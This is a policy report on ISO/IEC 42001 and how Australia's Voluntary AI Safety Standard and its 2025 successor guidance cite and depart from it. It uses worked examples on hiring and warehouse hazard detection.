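# Government AI guidance built on ISO/IEC 42001: Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and its counterparts in other countries

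## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how a country adopts it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members come from national standards organisations, published it in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

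Several governments have made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard or written voluntary guidance around it, some while considering legislation and some instead of legislating. Australia adopted the standard and also wrote guidance. Its national standards body, Standards Australia, published the text as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in February 2024. That September, the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (VAISS, 2024). Despite its name, the VAISS is government guidance, not a Standards Australia document. It consists of ten guardrails, or groups of recommended actions. The government replaced it in October 2025 with the Guidance for AI Adoption.

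### Clauses 4 to 10

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages a particular concern. Older examples are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. In practice, this means written policies, people named as responsible, routines for finding and treating risks, and scheduled checks.

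ISO's product page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard sets no level of accuracy that an AI model must reach and no measure of fairness that it must pass. A product standard, such as one for bicycle helmets, does set properties that a laboratory can test. Critics object that ISO/IEC 42001 checks process and not results.

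The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Other ISO management system standards use the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already works to ISO/IEC 27001 can extend its management system.

Clause 4, on context, requires an organisation to determine its role (producer, provider or user of AI, or several of these), whose expectations matter, and the boundaries of its management system. An organisation may draw those boundaries around a single division. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to establish an AI policy, assign responsibilities and commit to meeting applicable requirements.

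Most of the requirements specific to AI are in clause 6, on planning. The organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses its risks against those criteria and decides how to treat the ones that need it. It also assesses the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies. Finally, it sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable".

Clause 7 covers support, which includes money, competent staff, communication and the control of documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans, repeat both assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes, and control relevant products and services that it buys. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the system, audit itself and report the results to top management. Clause 10 requires continual improvement and a procedure for dealing with nonconformities, which are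 requirements the organisation has failed to meet.

### The Annex A controls

Annex A follows the clauses and lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or modify a risk. India's edition of the standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces all of them. The controls fall into nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most are a sentence long. For example, A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system, and A.6.2.8 requires event logs at least while a system is in use.

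An organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls in Annex A. Under clause 6.1.3, it chooses how to treat each risk, determines which controls the treatment needs, and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. If Annex A has no suitable control, the organisation designs its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or excluding each one. It may exclude a control if, for example, its risk assessment found no need for it. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. Two organisations can therefore meet the standard with different controls, and their statements of applicability show the differences.

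Annex B has about 25 pages of guidance on implementing the controls. An organisation does not have to explain in its statement of applicability why it followed or ignored that guidance.

### A small firm with a hiring tool

A hypothetical freight company with sixty staff rents a tool that reads and ranks job applications. Its duties in this example are those of the standard. The company is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system to provide a product or service, and the supplier that built the tool is the developer. The company limits its management system to recruitment, its director signs a short AI policy, and the office manager takes responsibility for the rest.

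The manager starts with the risk assessment. The tool might rank good drivers low, or disadvantage women or older applicants. The supplier might change the model without telling anyone, and the recruiter might stop reading the applications at the bottom of the list. For each risk, the manager estimates the consequences for the company, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where possible, and compares the result with the company's criteria. One criterion is that the tool should shortlist women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. The company chose that figure itself because ISO/IEC 42001 does not set one.

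The impact assessment covers how the same tool affects applicants. Under the guidance in Annex B, an organisation should consider effects on "the legal position or life opportunities of individuals", and a ranking of job applicants has such effects. The assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse, such as a busy depot manager who rejects everyone below the top ten. The company then uses the results to update its risk assessment, where it now rates the risk of unfair ranking as high.

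The company then chooses its controls. It leaves out A.6.1.3, on processes for designing and developing AI, and A.7.6, on preparing data, giving as its reason that it trains no models. It keeps A.7.4, on data quality, because that control also covers data used to operate a system, in this case the applications. It includes A.10.3, on suppliers, and A.8.3, on letting applicants report harm. It also adds its own control, a quarterly comparison of shortlisting rates.

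Annex A has no separate control for human oversight. It appears in the Annex B guidance on A.9.3, the control on objectives for responsible use, where one option is a human reviewer with authority to override the system. The company adopts this option and requires its recruiter to read ten low-ranked applications for every vacancy. A company that included A.9.3 but did not adopt the option would not have to justify the omission in its statement of applicability.

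Six months later an internal audit is due. Auditors must be impartial, which is difficult in an office where everyone works together, but the standard allows an outsider to do the internal audit. The company hires a consultant, who finds that the recruiter stopped reading low-ranked applications in March and that nobody ran the last quarterly comparison. Both are nonconformities, because the company broke its own rules. The consultant runs the comparison and finds that the tool shortlisted 30 of 120 men (25 per cent) and 12 of 80 women (15 per cent). The rate for women is 60 per cent of the rate for men, well below the company's minimum.

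Following clause 10.2, the company suspends the tool and has a person reread the rejected applications. It looks for the cause and finds that the tool had been marking applicants down for gaps in employment since a February update, and that the contract did not require the supplier to give notice of updates. It checks whether the same fault affected its office vacancies. It negotiates a notice clause, repeats the risk assessment, and makes a named person, with a deputy, responsible for the quarterly comparison. A quarter later it reviews whether these measures worked and sends the records to the director for the management review.

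If the company had not set its 80 per cent limit, the audit might still have found the unread applications, but the gap between men and women would not have broken any of the company's own rules. Anti-discrimination law would apply either way.

### How the text became an Australian Standard

Standards Australia is a non-government, not-for-profit organisation. Its *Our Process* describes six stages for a new Australian Standard: proposal, kick-off, drafting, public comment, ballot and publication. Proposals come from the Australian community, and any member of the public can register to support or oppose one, according to its *Proposal Consultation*. Under an older guide from Standards Australia (2018), proposals to adopt an international text unchanged could be submitted at any time of year and bypassed the process that ranks other projects for resources.

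A technical committee then considers whether to adopt the international standard, modify it or write a new one, according to the Department of Finance's *Best Practice Handbook on Standards and Conformance Policy* (2026). Standards Australia's catalogue entry *Information technology* (2024) identifies IT-043 as the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. Outside organisations supply committee members; the Australian Computer Society's *Standards Australia Representatives*, for example, lists a data scientist on IT-043. The public normally has nine weeks to comment on a draft. The committee then votes, and members who vote against the draft must give technical reasons. Publication requires committee consensus and final approval by, or on behalf of, Standards Australia's Standards Development and Accreditation Committee.

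A national standard can correspond to an international one in three degrees: identical, modified or not equivalent. AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an identical adoption, so it has the same technical content as the international text. Identical adoptions allow only minor changes. The Indian edition, also identical, has a foreword explaining that "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard" and how the decimal comma is used. The Australian edition adds a preface and puts the letters AS in front of the number. According to the Department of Finance, Standards Australia's policy permits local variations only where there is a demonstrable and unacceptable risk to health and safety. An Australian company using the standard therefore works to the same requirements as a foreign competitor, and those requirements do not specifically address Australian law.

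The IEC (2023) catalogue entry dates the international standard to 18 December 2023, and Standards Australia (2024) announced the adoption sixty days later, on 16 February 2024. That gap is three days too short for a full nine-week comment period, so the committee either released a draft before the international text was published or took a shorter route. A shorter route may have existed, since Standards Australia's *Alternative path for Australian standards development* (2023) had proposed a streamlined, opt-in process for international adoptions. The catalogue lists a draft, DR AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, but gives no date for it.

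### Adoption, certification and citation

Australia's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 makes the text an Australian Standard but does not oblige anyone to comply with it. A standard becomes legally binding only when federal, state or territory legislation requires compliance, and the Department of Finance reserves the term "mandatory standard" for that case.

Certification applies to a single organisation. An outside auditor examines its management system and confirms that it meets the standard. Standards Australia does not certify organisations. In a description of itself that a trade body reprints in PSMA's *Safety & Compliance Forum*, it disclaims responsibility for "enforcing, regulating or certifying compliance". Certification bodies do this work, and an accreditation body evaluates whether they are competent and impartial. The accreditation body for certifiers of management systems in Australia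 is the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand (JASANZ). It belongs to the Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international association that began work in January 2026 and through which members can recognise one another's accreditations. The Department of Finance writes that an independent assessor "ideally" holds accreditation, so a customer who receives a certificate should check who accredited the certifier. The customer should also check which parts of the company the certificate covers.

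A company may also declare that it conforms, or let a customer inspect it. None of these routes has legal force of its own, but a large buyer can require its suppliers by contract to conform to the standard, and can enforce that term if they do not. The standard obliges a company to commit to meeting the requirements that apply to it, but regulators and courts decide whether the company in fact obeys the law. Standards Australia therefore went too far when it wrote in its 2024 announcement that companies that adhere to the standard can "ensure regulatory compliance".

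A government department can also cite the standard in guidance such as the VAISS and recommend practices that match it, but readers are free to ignore both. The Department of Finance notes that following a voluntary standard cited in a non-binding document may still reduce liability, because a court may consider it when deciding whether someone complied with the law. However, its examples are work health and safety codes and the building code, which have legislation behind them, while the VAISS does not. A judge could treat the VAISS or ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of what a careful company does, but no statute directs the judge to do so.

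### The price of the text

ISO sells the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 for 225 Swiss francs. Standards Australia sells its identical edition for A$242.18 including tax, under a single-user licence that prohibits sharing. Wikipedia's *Standards Australia* article mentions free online access to three standards a year, but only for personal, non-commercial use, which does not help the freight company. The VAISS is free, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, distribute and adapt it if they credit the source.

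A$242 is a minor expense for a company about to pay an auditor, but it probably matters more to a five-person business that only wants to find out whether the standard is relevant to it. The Department of Finance reports that registered users of Australia's National Construction Code rose from 12,000 to 200,000 when the code became free in 2015, though builders have to comply with that code and would have had more reason to look at it.

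The copyright terms of ISO/IEC 42001 restrict its use more than its price does. A trade association can rewrite the VAISS for hairdressers and send it to every member, but it cannot do the same with ISO/IEC 42001 because ISO and IEC forbid reproduction without written permission. A government that wants to base free guidance on the standard also needs that permission, or it has to paraphrase the clauses and cite their numbers. Readers who want to check the paraphrase against the original will usually have to buy a copy.

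## How Australia's ten guardrails use ISO/IEC 42001

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the VAISS through its National AI Centre. Data61 (part of the national science agency, CSIRO), the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute helped develop it. Standards Australia, the competition regulator, the eSafety Commissioner and the National Indigenous Australians Agency reviewed the draft.

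According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*, Australian organisations were managing AI inconsistently and did not know what responsible use required. *Preparing for voluntary standards and mandatory legislation* (Bloch and Orban, 2024), a law firm's briefing, reports that the government published an index of AI practices on 5 September 2024, the same day as the VAISS. In the index, 78 per cent of organisations believed their AI systems matched Australia's AI Ethics Principles, but only 29 per cent had the practices in place to achieve this. The department also wanted to prepare businesses for the mandatory guardrails the government was then considering.

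The guardrails apply to developers and deployers, but the department wrote mainly for deployers. Deployers make up most of the Australian businesses that use AI, and feedback during drafting suggested that they most needed help. The department deferred more technical advice for developers to a later version.

| Guardrail | What an organisation should do | Numbered actions | Endnotes | Endnotes citing ISO/IEC 42001 |
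|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make people accountable for AI, set a strategy and train staff | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | Identify and reduce risks | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | Protect AI systems and manage data quality and provenance | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | Keep meaningful human oversight | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | 12 | 7 | 6 |
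| 7 | Let affected people challenge uses and outcomes | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Share information along the supply chain | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Keep records that third parties can check | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | Engage stakeholders, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | | 116 | 83 | 66 |

An organisation must adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the VAISS fully, although some actions apply only "where applicable" or where the risk warrants them. ISO/IEC 42001 is more flexible about its Annex A controls.

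### How a guardrail is built

Guardrail 2, on risk, has one part for the organisation as a whole and another for each AI system. Each part opens with a commitment. The second commits the organisation to assessing its AI systems against its own risk tolerance, and is followed by a short warning that the same system can carry different risks in different uses.

The numbered actions come next. Under action 2.2.2, the organisation carries out and documents an impact assessment for any system that may expose people to harm. Endnote 35 cites clauses 6.1.1, 6.1.4 and 8.4 of AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as the source. The guardrail ends with advice that the organisation should, when procuring a system, find out how the supplier manages risk, get enough information to do its own assessment, and put the agreed process in the contract. Every guardrail except the first includes procurement advice.

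### What the endnotes cite

Of the 83 notes to the guardrails (notes 10 to 92), 66 cite ISO/IEC 42001. Three of those also cite the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Of the other 17 notes, five cite World Economic Forum guidelines on buying AI, four cite only the NIST framework, three cite Australia's privacy regulator, two cite British procurement guidelines and two cite the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency. The remaining note cites ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on AI for boards and other governing bodies.

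Although 80 per cent of the notes cite ISO/IEC 42001, that figure overstates how much of the VAISS has a source in the standard, because many actions have no note. Of the 116 actions, 64 (55 per cent) cite the standard, ten cite only something else and 42 cite nothing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that "each requirement" in the guardrails "gives references" to relevant standards or practices. This is nearly right if it meant the 23 commitments rather than the individual actions, but the commitments on supply-chain transparency and organisational diversity have no references. The department's online edition, *The 10 guardrails*, omits the endnotes, so its readers cannot trace any action to a clause.

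All seven notes on procurement advice cite the World Economic Forum or the British government. The notes to the actions cite 21 of the 38 Annex A controls directly and two more through the guidance in Annex B. The 15 uncited controls include A.6.2.8, on event logs, and A.8.2, on information for users, although the guardrails cover both subjects. They also include A.8.4, on telling users about incidents. Under the VAISS, a deployer reports incidents to its supplier and considers its duties after a data breach, but no action covers telling users about incidents in general.

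### How close the matches are

Readers can check the citations against the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 in the identical edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards. The table lists some of these citations.

| VAISS action | Provision cited | What the provision covers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.2: assess the impact of systems that may harm people | 6.1.1, 6.1.4, 8.4 | Risk planning; a process for impact assessments; carrying them out at planned intervals | Close |
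| 3.2.1: define requirements for data quality, provenance and preparation | A.7.4, A.7.5, A.7.6 | Data quality, provenance and preparation, in that order | Close |
| 10.1.1 to 10.1.3: identify stakeholders, their needs, and which needs to address | 4.2 | The same three steps, for "interested parties" | Almost a paraphrase |
| 7.1.3: let people raise challenges, seek remedies and receive responses | 7.4, A.8.3 | Planning communications; letting people report adverse impacts | Partial |
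| 4.5.1: audit an AI system if its risk warrants it | 9.2 | Auditing the management system | Different object |
| 1.1.4: document responsibilities for AI | A.3.3 | Reporting concerns | Wrong provision |
| 5.1.6: make someone accountable for overseeing third parties | 10.2 | Correcting nonconformities | Wrong provision |

The last two look like numbering errors. Control A.3.2, on roles and responsibilities, would fit action 1.1.4, but the VAISS cites it one note later, for providing enough resources, which the control does not cover. Action 1.3.2, which says staff should have a way to raise concerns, cites clauses 5.1 and 7.2 but not A.3.3, the control on that subject. For action 5.1.6, the department probably left the "A" off A.10.2, the control on allocating responsibilities among an organisation, its suppliers and its customers.

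Notes 41 and 42 also cite a clause 4.1.1 that does not exist. Note 29 cites MAP 1.6 of the NIST framework for setting a risk tolerance, but in the version of the framework that NIST matched with ISO/IEC 42001, MAP 1.5 covers risk tolerance and MAP 1.6 covers system requirements. These errors don't change what a business should do under the VAISS, but a compliance officer who used the notes to find passages in ISO/IEC 42001 would sometimes look in the wrong place.

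The mismatch over audits matters more. Clause 9.2 requires an organisation to check whether its management system meets the standard and works in practice, while action 4.5.1 has it check an AI system against that system's acceptance criteria. Both call for impartial auditors, but a company could audit its chatbot thoroughly and never find out that its risk register was two years old. The two documents also use "scope" differently. Action 9.2.2 covers the scope of each AI system, meaning its intended uses and limits, but its note cites clause 4.3, which covers the boundaries of the management system.

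Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, warns that tables matching frameworks control by control can hide differences in what each framework governs. Dhiman compared ISO/IEC 42001 with American and European frameworks, but the warning also applies to these notes. A company that followed every guardrail would have done much of the work for certification, but it would still need an internal audit of its management system, a statement of applicability and a formal management review. The guardrails don't require any of these in the form that ISO/IEC 42001 does.

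### Supply-chain transparency

Most of guardrail 8 has a counterpart in control group A.10 and the accompanying guidance, although the guardrail has no endnotes. Under action 8.1.1, developers should tell deployers about a system's capabilities and limits, its architecture, test results, known risks, data and security practices. Annex B advises organisations to make sure that their suppliers deliver adequate documentation, and its lists of suitable contents include most of the same items. Action 8.1.3, on agreeing who monitors the system and who fixes faults, corresponds to control A.10.2. The VAISS cites only one A.10 control, A.10.3 on suppliers, and does so under guardrail 6.

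The VAISS is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about what deployers should report to developers. Deployers should report how they expect to use the system, any unwanted bias, and faults and incidents. If privacy prevents them from sharing real cases of bias, they can send synthetic data that reproduce the problem. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of this by advising organisations to raise concerns with suppliers and require them to correct systems that do not perform as intended.

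Guardrail 8 would have helped the freight company in the earlier example, whose supplier changed the hiring tool without notice. Under action 8.1.3, the two companies would have agreed at the start who was responsible for updates. However, developers need to share only what they can "while protecting commercially sensitive information". The guardrail does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and a sixty-person company has little power to dispute a large supplier's judgment.

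### What Australia added

Some additions refer to Australian law and government policy. Under guardrail 3, an organisation documents how it has applied the Australian Privacy Principles, part of federal privacy law, to each AI system. It also considers its duties under the national data breach reporting scheme. Guardrail 6 covers reporting under the Online Safety Act.

Guardrail 3 also calls for the Essential Eight, a set of basic cybersecurity measures from the Australian Signals Directorate that was not designed for AI. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 lists data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as threats to consider. The guardrails mention none of these, though they call for a review of security practices and for adversarial testing of general-purpose systems.

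ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the principle that First Nations peoples have the right to decide who may collect, own and use their data. The introduction to the guardrails draws on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and says that organisations need free, prior and informed consent before starting AI projects that use First Nations data or affect First Nations communities. It also says that communities must be able to withdraw consent if the data is used in ways they did not agree to. The numbered actions are weaker. Actions 3.1.5 and 3.2.6 list Indigenous Data Sovereignty with intellectual property, privacy and contractual rights, and require only a process for managing those rights and a record of them. An organisation that used the actions as a checklist could miss the need for consent.

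Contestability means that people affected by an AI system can challenge its use or its results. It is one of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, which is probably why it has its own guardrail. Control A.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires only a way for people to report adverse impacts. Under guardrail 7, an organisation should also let people request a remedy, respond to those requests, have a named person oversee challenges, and have a process for reviewing them. A rejected applicant to the freight company could therefore ask it to reconsider the application. The VAISS sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal outside the company.

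The VAISS also emphasises human oversight more than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers it mainly in optional guidance. Under guardrail 5, an organisation decides before using each system what oversight and intervention the system needs, and gives the accountable person the authority to intervene. The guardrail's notes don't cite A.9.3, the control whose guidance covers such oversight.

### The warehouse example

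Of the four worked examples in the VAISS, the one with the most numbers concerns a fictional manufacturer, ManufaxCo, which is both the developer and the deployer of a system called SafeZone. SafeZone monitors camera feeds for spills, obstructions and people entering unsafe areas, and also responds to workers' voices.

The company's risk assessment identifies concerns about reliability, fairness and privacy, and the person accountable for the system sets acceptance criteria for each. Speech recognition must be at least 90 per cent accurate across accents and dialects, for example, and the system must pass a privacy audit. Two criteria cover the detection of hazards:

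- **Recall**, the share of real hazards that the system detects, must be greater than 0.9.
- **The false discovery rate**, the share of alarms that are false, must be less than 0.3.

Suppose a test contains 100 real hazards and SafeZone detects 91. Its recall is 0.91, so it passes despite missing nine hazards. It can also raise up to 38 false alarms and still pass, because 38 of 129 alarms gives a false discovery rate of about 0.29, which is below the limit of 0.3. With 39 false alarms, the rate would reach 0.3.

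If the 100 hazards were 60 spills, 31 obstructions and nine people in unsafe areas, SafeZone could detect every spill and obstruction, miss all nine people and still meet these limits. ManufaxCo tests different types of hazard but sets no separate minimum for each. The false discovery rate also depends on how many real hazards occur. In a quieter period with 20 real hazards, a system that detected 19 and still raised 38 false alarms would fail badly, because two thirds of its alarms would be false. A company that staged many hazards for its test could make the same system look much better than it would in daily use. To reduce this risk, Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 advises that test conditions should reflect real operation as closely as possible.

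The best argument for the process is that it finds real faults and leads to repairs. In the example, the first tests find too many false alarms. The developers trace them to differences between the training data and the pilot plant, such as lighting and camera angles, and retest the system with new data. Workers report that the voice system struggles with some accents, so the company switches to another vendor's model. After deployment, new machinery creates hazards that SafeZone does not recognise. Workers report several near misses, and the company retrains the system.

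### Process, results and who sets the threshold

Critics object that such frameworks check whether a company followed a process but let the company decide what result is good enough. ManufaxCo could have carried out the same steps while requiring recall of only 0.6, which would have meant accepting nearly 40 missed hazards in every 100. Under Action 4.2.1, the criteria should adequately control each harm, but the company judges what is adequate.

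ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the same choice open. In one example in Annex B, an organisation chooses the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and then sets the score its system must reach. SafeZone's result above gives an F1 score of about 0.79. A detector with 91 correct alarms, nine false alarms and 38 missed hazards would get the same score, because F1 gives equal weight to both kinds of error. The second detector is clearly worse for a warehouse, and it would fail ManufaxCo's separate minimum for recall.

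*ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "light on detail" and warns that it will not suit organisations that want a complete set of rules. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) similarly criticises the VAISS for staying at the level of policy and not prescribing the technical designs needed to meet its aims.

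The usual reply is that acceptable risk depends on context, so no single threshold could suit every system. Dhiman says ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Another VAISS example supports this. EcoRetail, a fictional chain of shops, considers facial recognition that is 99 per cent accurate, which could mean three wrong identifications a day among 300 visitors. The company decides against the system after its staff learn that accuracy falls to 95 per cent for some racial groups. ManufaxCo accepts a higher error rate, and both decisions are defensible. A false match could lead a shop to detain an innocent customer, whereas a missed spill may leave a warehouse no worse off than it was without cameras, if its other safety measures stay in place and workers do not come to rely on the alarm.

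This reply is a good argument against a universal threshold, but it does not show that the company should choose the threshold alone. ManufaxCo loses money when a false alarm stops work, while its workers bear most of the physical risk when an alarm fails to sound. This gives the company a reason, which its workers do not share, to tolerate missed hazards. A safety regulator could set a minimum for warehouse detection systems without setting one for shops or chatbots.

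The VAISS limits the company's discretion in two ways. Under action 4.3.3, a system must meet all its acceptance criteria before deployment, whereas Annex B allows an organisation that misses its criteria to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies". Under action 4.2.1, the company must record why it chose each criterion and considers it adequate. That record could matter after an accident, because negligence law still applies, and Bloch and Orban expected regulators to look to the VAISS when enforcing existing laws. But the department's own example gives no reason for choosing 0.9 or 0.3.

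## How Australian guidance changed after 2024

In September 2024 the Australian government published the VAISS, which contained ten voluntary guardrails. That month, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) sought comment on ten mandatory guardrails that the government was considering for high-risk uses of AI. The first nine closely matched those in the VAISS. The tenth replaced stakeholder engagement with a conformity assessment, a check that an organisation has met the guardrails. The department told businesses that adopting the VAISS would help them prepare for future regulation. By the end of 2025 the government had shelved the mandatory guardrails and replaced the VAISS.

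### The proposal for mandatory guardrails

Whether a use of AI counted as high-risk would have depended on its possible effects, including those on people's rights, health and safety, and on how severe and widespread they were. One of the department's examples of a high-risk use was a tool that scans CVs and decides whether applicants are suitable for a job. The freight company in the earlier example would therefore probably have had legal duties as the deployer of its hiring tool. Software that fills in payroll information from attendance records was unlikely to count as high-risk. The department also proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, because people can use them in ways their developers did not foresee.

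A high-risk system would have needed a conformity assessment before it went on the market, periodically afterwards, and after any change that significantly affected compliance. The developer, an outside body or a government regulator could have done the assessment. An organisation that passed would have received a certificate it could show the public.

This proposal could have given ISO/IEC 42001 a legal role in Australia. The department wrote that Australia could consider letting organisations show compliance with the law by following a standard, as the European Union's AI Act does. It suggested ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide for the guardrail on risk management. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably not have been enough for a conformity assessment, because the certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the assessment concerned the organisation's legal duties for a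 particular high-risk system.

The department asked which of three legislative routes would work best. Parliament could amend existing laws sector by sector, pass framework legislation for existing regulators to enforce, or pass an AI Act with its own enforcement.

### The National AI Plan

The consultation drew more than 300 responses, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Industry respondents argued that mandatory guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation, and the government decided not to proceed with them "at this time".

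The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (December 2025) relies mainly on existing laws to deal with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. Its chapter on safety does not mention the mandatory guardrails. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison, concludes that Australia will have no standalone AI Act and will not make the proposed guardrails mandatory. The government kept the option, however, of regulating further if existing laws prove insufficient.

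The department had also changed its description of those laws. In September 2024 it wrote that consultations had shown the regulatory system to be "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Fifteen months later it described Australia's legal and regulatory frameworks as "robust". The plan offers some evidence for this, including a Treasury review that found consumer law protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of other goods. However, the 2024 paper had found that Australia had few rules on how companies develop and deploy AI before anyone is harmed, and the finding about consumer law does little to fill that gap.

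The plan also announced an AI Safety Institute, which will test AI systems, monitor risks and advise regulators. The plan describes no enforcement powers for the institute. It recommends the Guidance for AI Adoption to businesses that want to know what responsible use involves.

### Six practices in two versions

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025, about six weeks before the plan. The guidance condenses the ten guardrails into six practices covering accountability, effects on people, risk management, transparency, testing and monitoring, and human oversight.

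The department's National Artificial Intelligence Centre began work on the guidance in late 2024 to extend the VAISS to developers, and consulted industry as it went. Technical experts and companies with more AI experience valued the VAISS as a framework to compare their own procedures against. But most respondents wanted something shorter and easier to act on, especially for small and medium-sized businesses. Some also asked for more help with buying AI systems and labelling AI-generated content.

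The National Artificial Intelligence Centre responded by writing two versions. Foundations, for organisations in the early stages of using AI, has 30 short actions. Thirteen, such as appointing a senior leader, listing every AI system in a register and asking suppliers for proof of testing, come under "getting started". The longer version, Implementation Practices, has 74 numbered actions, compared with 116 in the VAISS, partly because it combines several old actions into one with lettered parts.

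A small company may still need the longer version. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025), another law firm's briefing, explains that Implementation Practices is for organisations with mature governance, technical development skills or high-risk uses. The freight company has only a high-risk use. Its office manager could begin with Foundations, but the centre cites tools that prioritise job applicants as an example of AI that can do serious harm.

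Implementation Practices marks eleven actions as particularly relevant to developers and one to deployers. Developers of general-purpose AI should, for example, test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether users can get around its restrictions. They should also share information about training data and the results of risk assessments.

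Other additions help deployers. Under action 3.4.1, organisations should report serious incidents to regulators, the public or both. This partly fills the gap in the VAISS on telling users about incidents. A new section on retiring AI systems calls for alternatives that keep critical functions running after a system goes offline.

The centre also removed some useful material. Implementation Practices has no extended worked examples like ManufaxCo's warehouse system and no procurement passages like those in the VAISS, although several of its actions concern suppliers and contracts. It still lists Indigenous Data Sovereignty among the data rights that organisations should manage, but omits the VAISS introduction's advice to seek free, prior and informed consent from First Nations communities.

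### What happened to individual guardrail actions

The centre says that the new guidance includes all the practices in the VAISS. A crosswalk table in an appendix matches each old action to one or more new ones.

| VAISS action | Target in the crosswalk | What the target covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.2: assess the impact of systems that may harm people | 3.2.3 a | Rating the severity and likelihood of harms, using a stakeholder impact assessment | Kept |
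| 4.2.1: set acceptance criteria and record why they are adequate | 5.1.2 | Setting and communicating acceptance criteria | Duty to record reasons dropped |
| 4.3.3: deploy a system only if it meets all its criteria | 5.1.5 | Getting documented authorisation, with reasons, based on test results | Weakened |
| 8.1.3: agree who monitors a system and fixes faults | 1.3.1 | Staff training | Kept, but in action 1.2.1 |
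| 7.1.5: have a process for reviewing challenges | 2.4.2 | Nothing, because the number does not exist | Kept, probably as action 2.3.2 |

The changes to testing matter most because they weaken both of the VAISS's limits on a company's discretion. The VAISS required a company to explain its thresholds and barred it from deploying a system that missed one. ManufaxCo required its system to detect more than 90 per cent of hazards, so a result of 88 per cent would have stopped deployment. Under the new guidance, the person accountable for the system could write down a reason for going ahead despite that result and authorise deployment. This is closer to the approach in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001.

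One argument for the change is that a system that narrowly misses one criterion may still be safer than the process it would replace. A strict rule might also encourage companies to set low thresholds that they know they can meet, and a written authorisation identifies who made the decision. However, the accountable person usually works for the company that wants to use the system, and the guidance calls for independent review of test results only for general-purpose AI and for uses that need enhanced practices.

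### What happened to the link with ISO/IEC 42001

The new guidance has no equivalent of the VAISS's endnotes, 66 of which cited ISO/IEC 42001. Both the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' original edition and the centre's edition state that the practices "draw on and are aligned with" international standards, including AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The centre's edition refers readers to "the Crosswalk" to see how, but the crosswalk in its appendix only matches VAISS actions to new actions and contains no ISO clauses or controls. The department's landing page provides a screening tool, templates for an AI policy and an AI register, and a list of definitions, but no mapping to ISO/IEC 42001.

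Apart from claiming alignment with the standard, Implementation Practices cites it only as the source of two definitions, and one of those citations misdates it to 2022. Foundations does not mention it.

Much of ISO/IEC 42001's content remains in the new guidance. Action 1.4.2, for example, covers finding deficiencies in the AI management system, documenting their root causes and correcting them, which is close to clause 10.2 of the standard. A compliance officer can sometimes recover a missing ISO reference by using the crosswalk to trace an action back to the VAISS. For example, the crosswalk matches action 5.4.2 a, on data quality, provenance and preparation, to VAISS action 3.2.1, whose endnote cites controls A.7.4, A.7.5 and A.7.6. This requires an edition of the VAISS that includes the endnotes.

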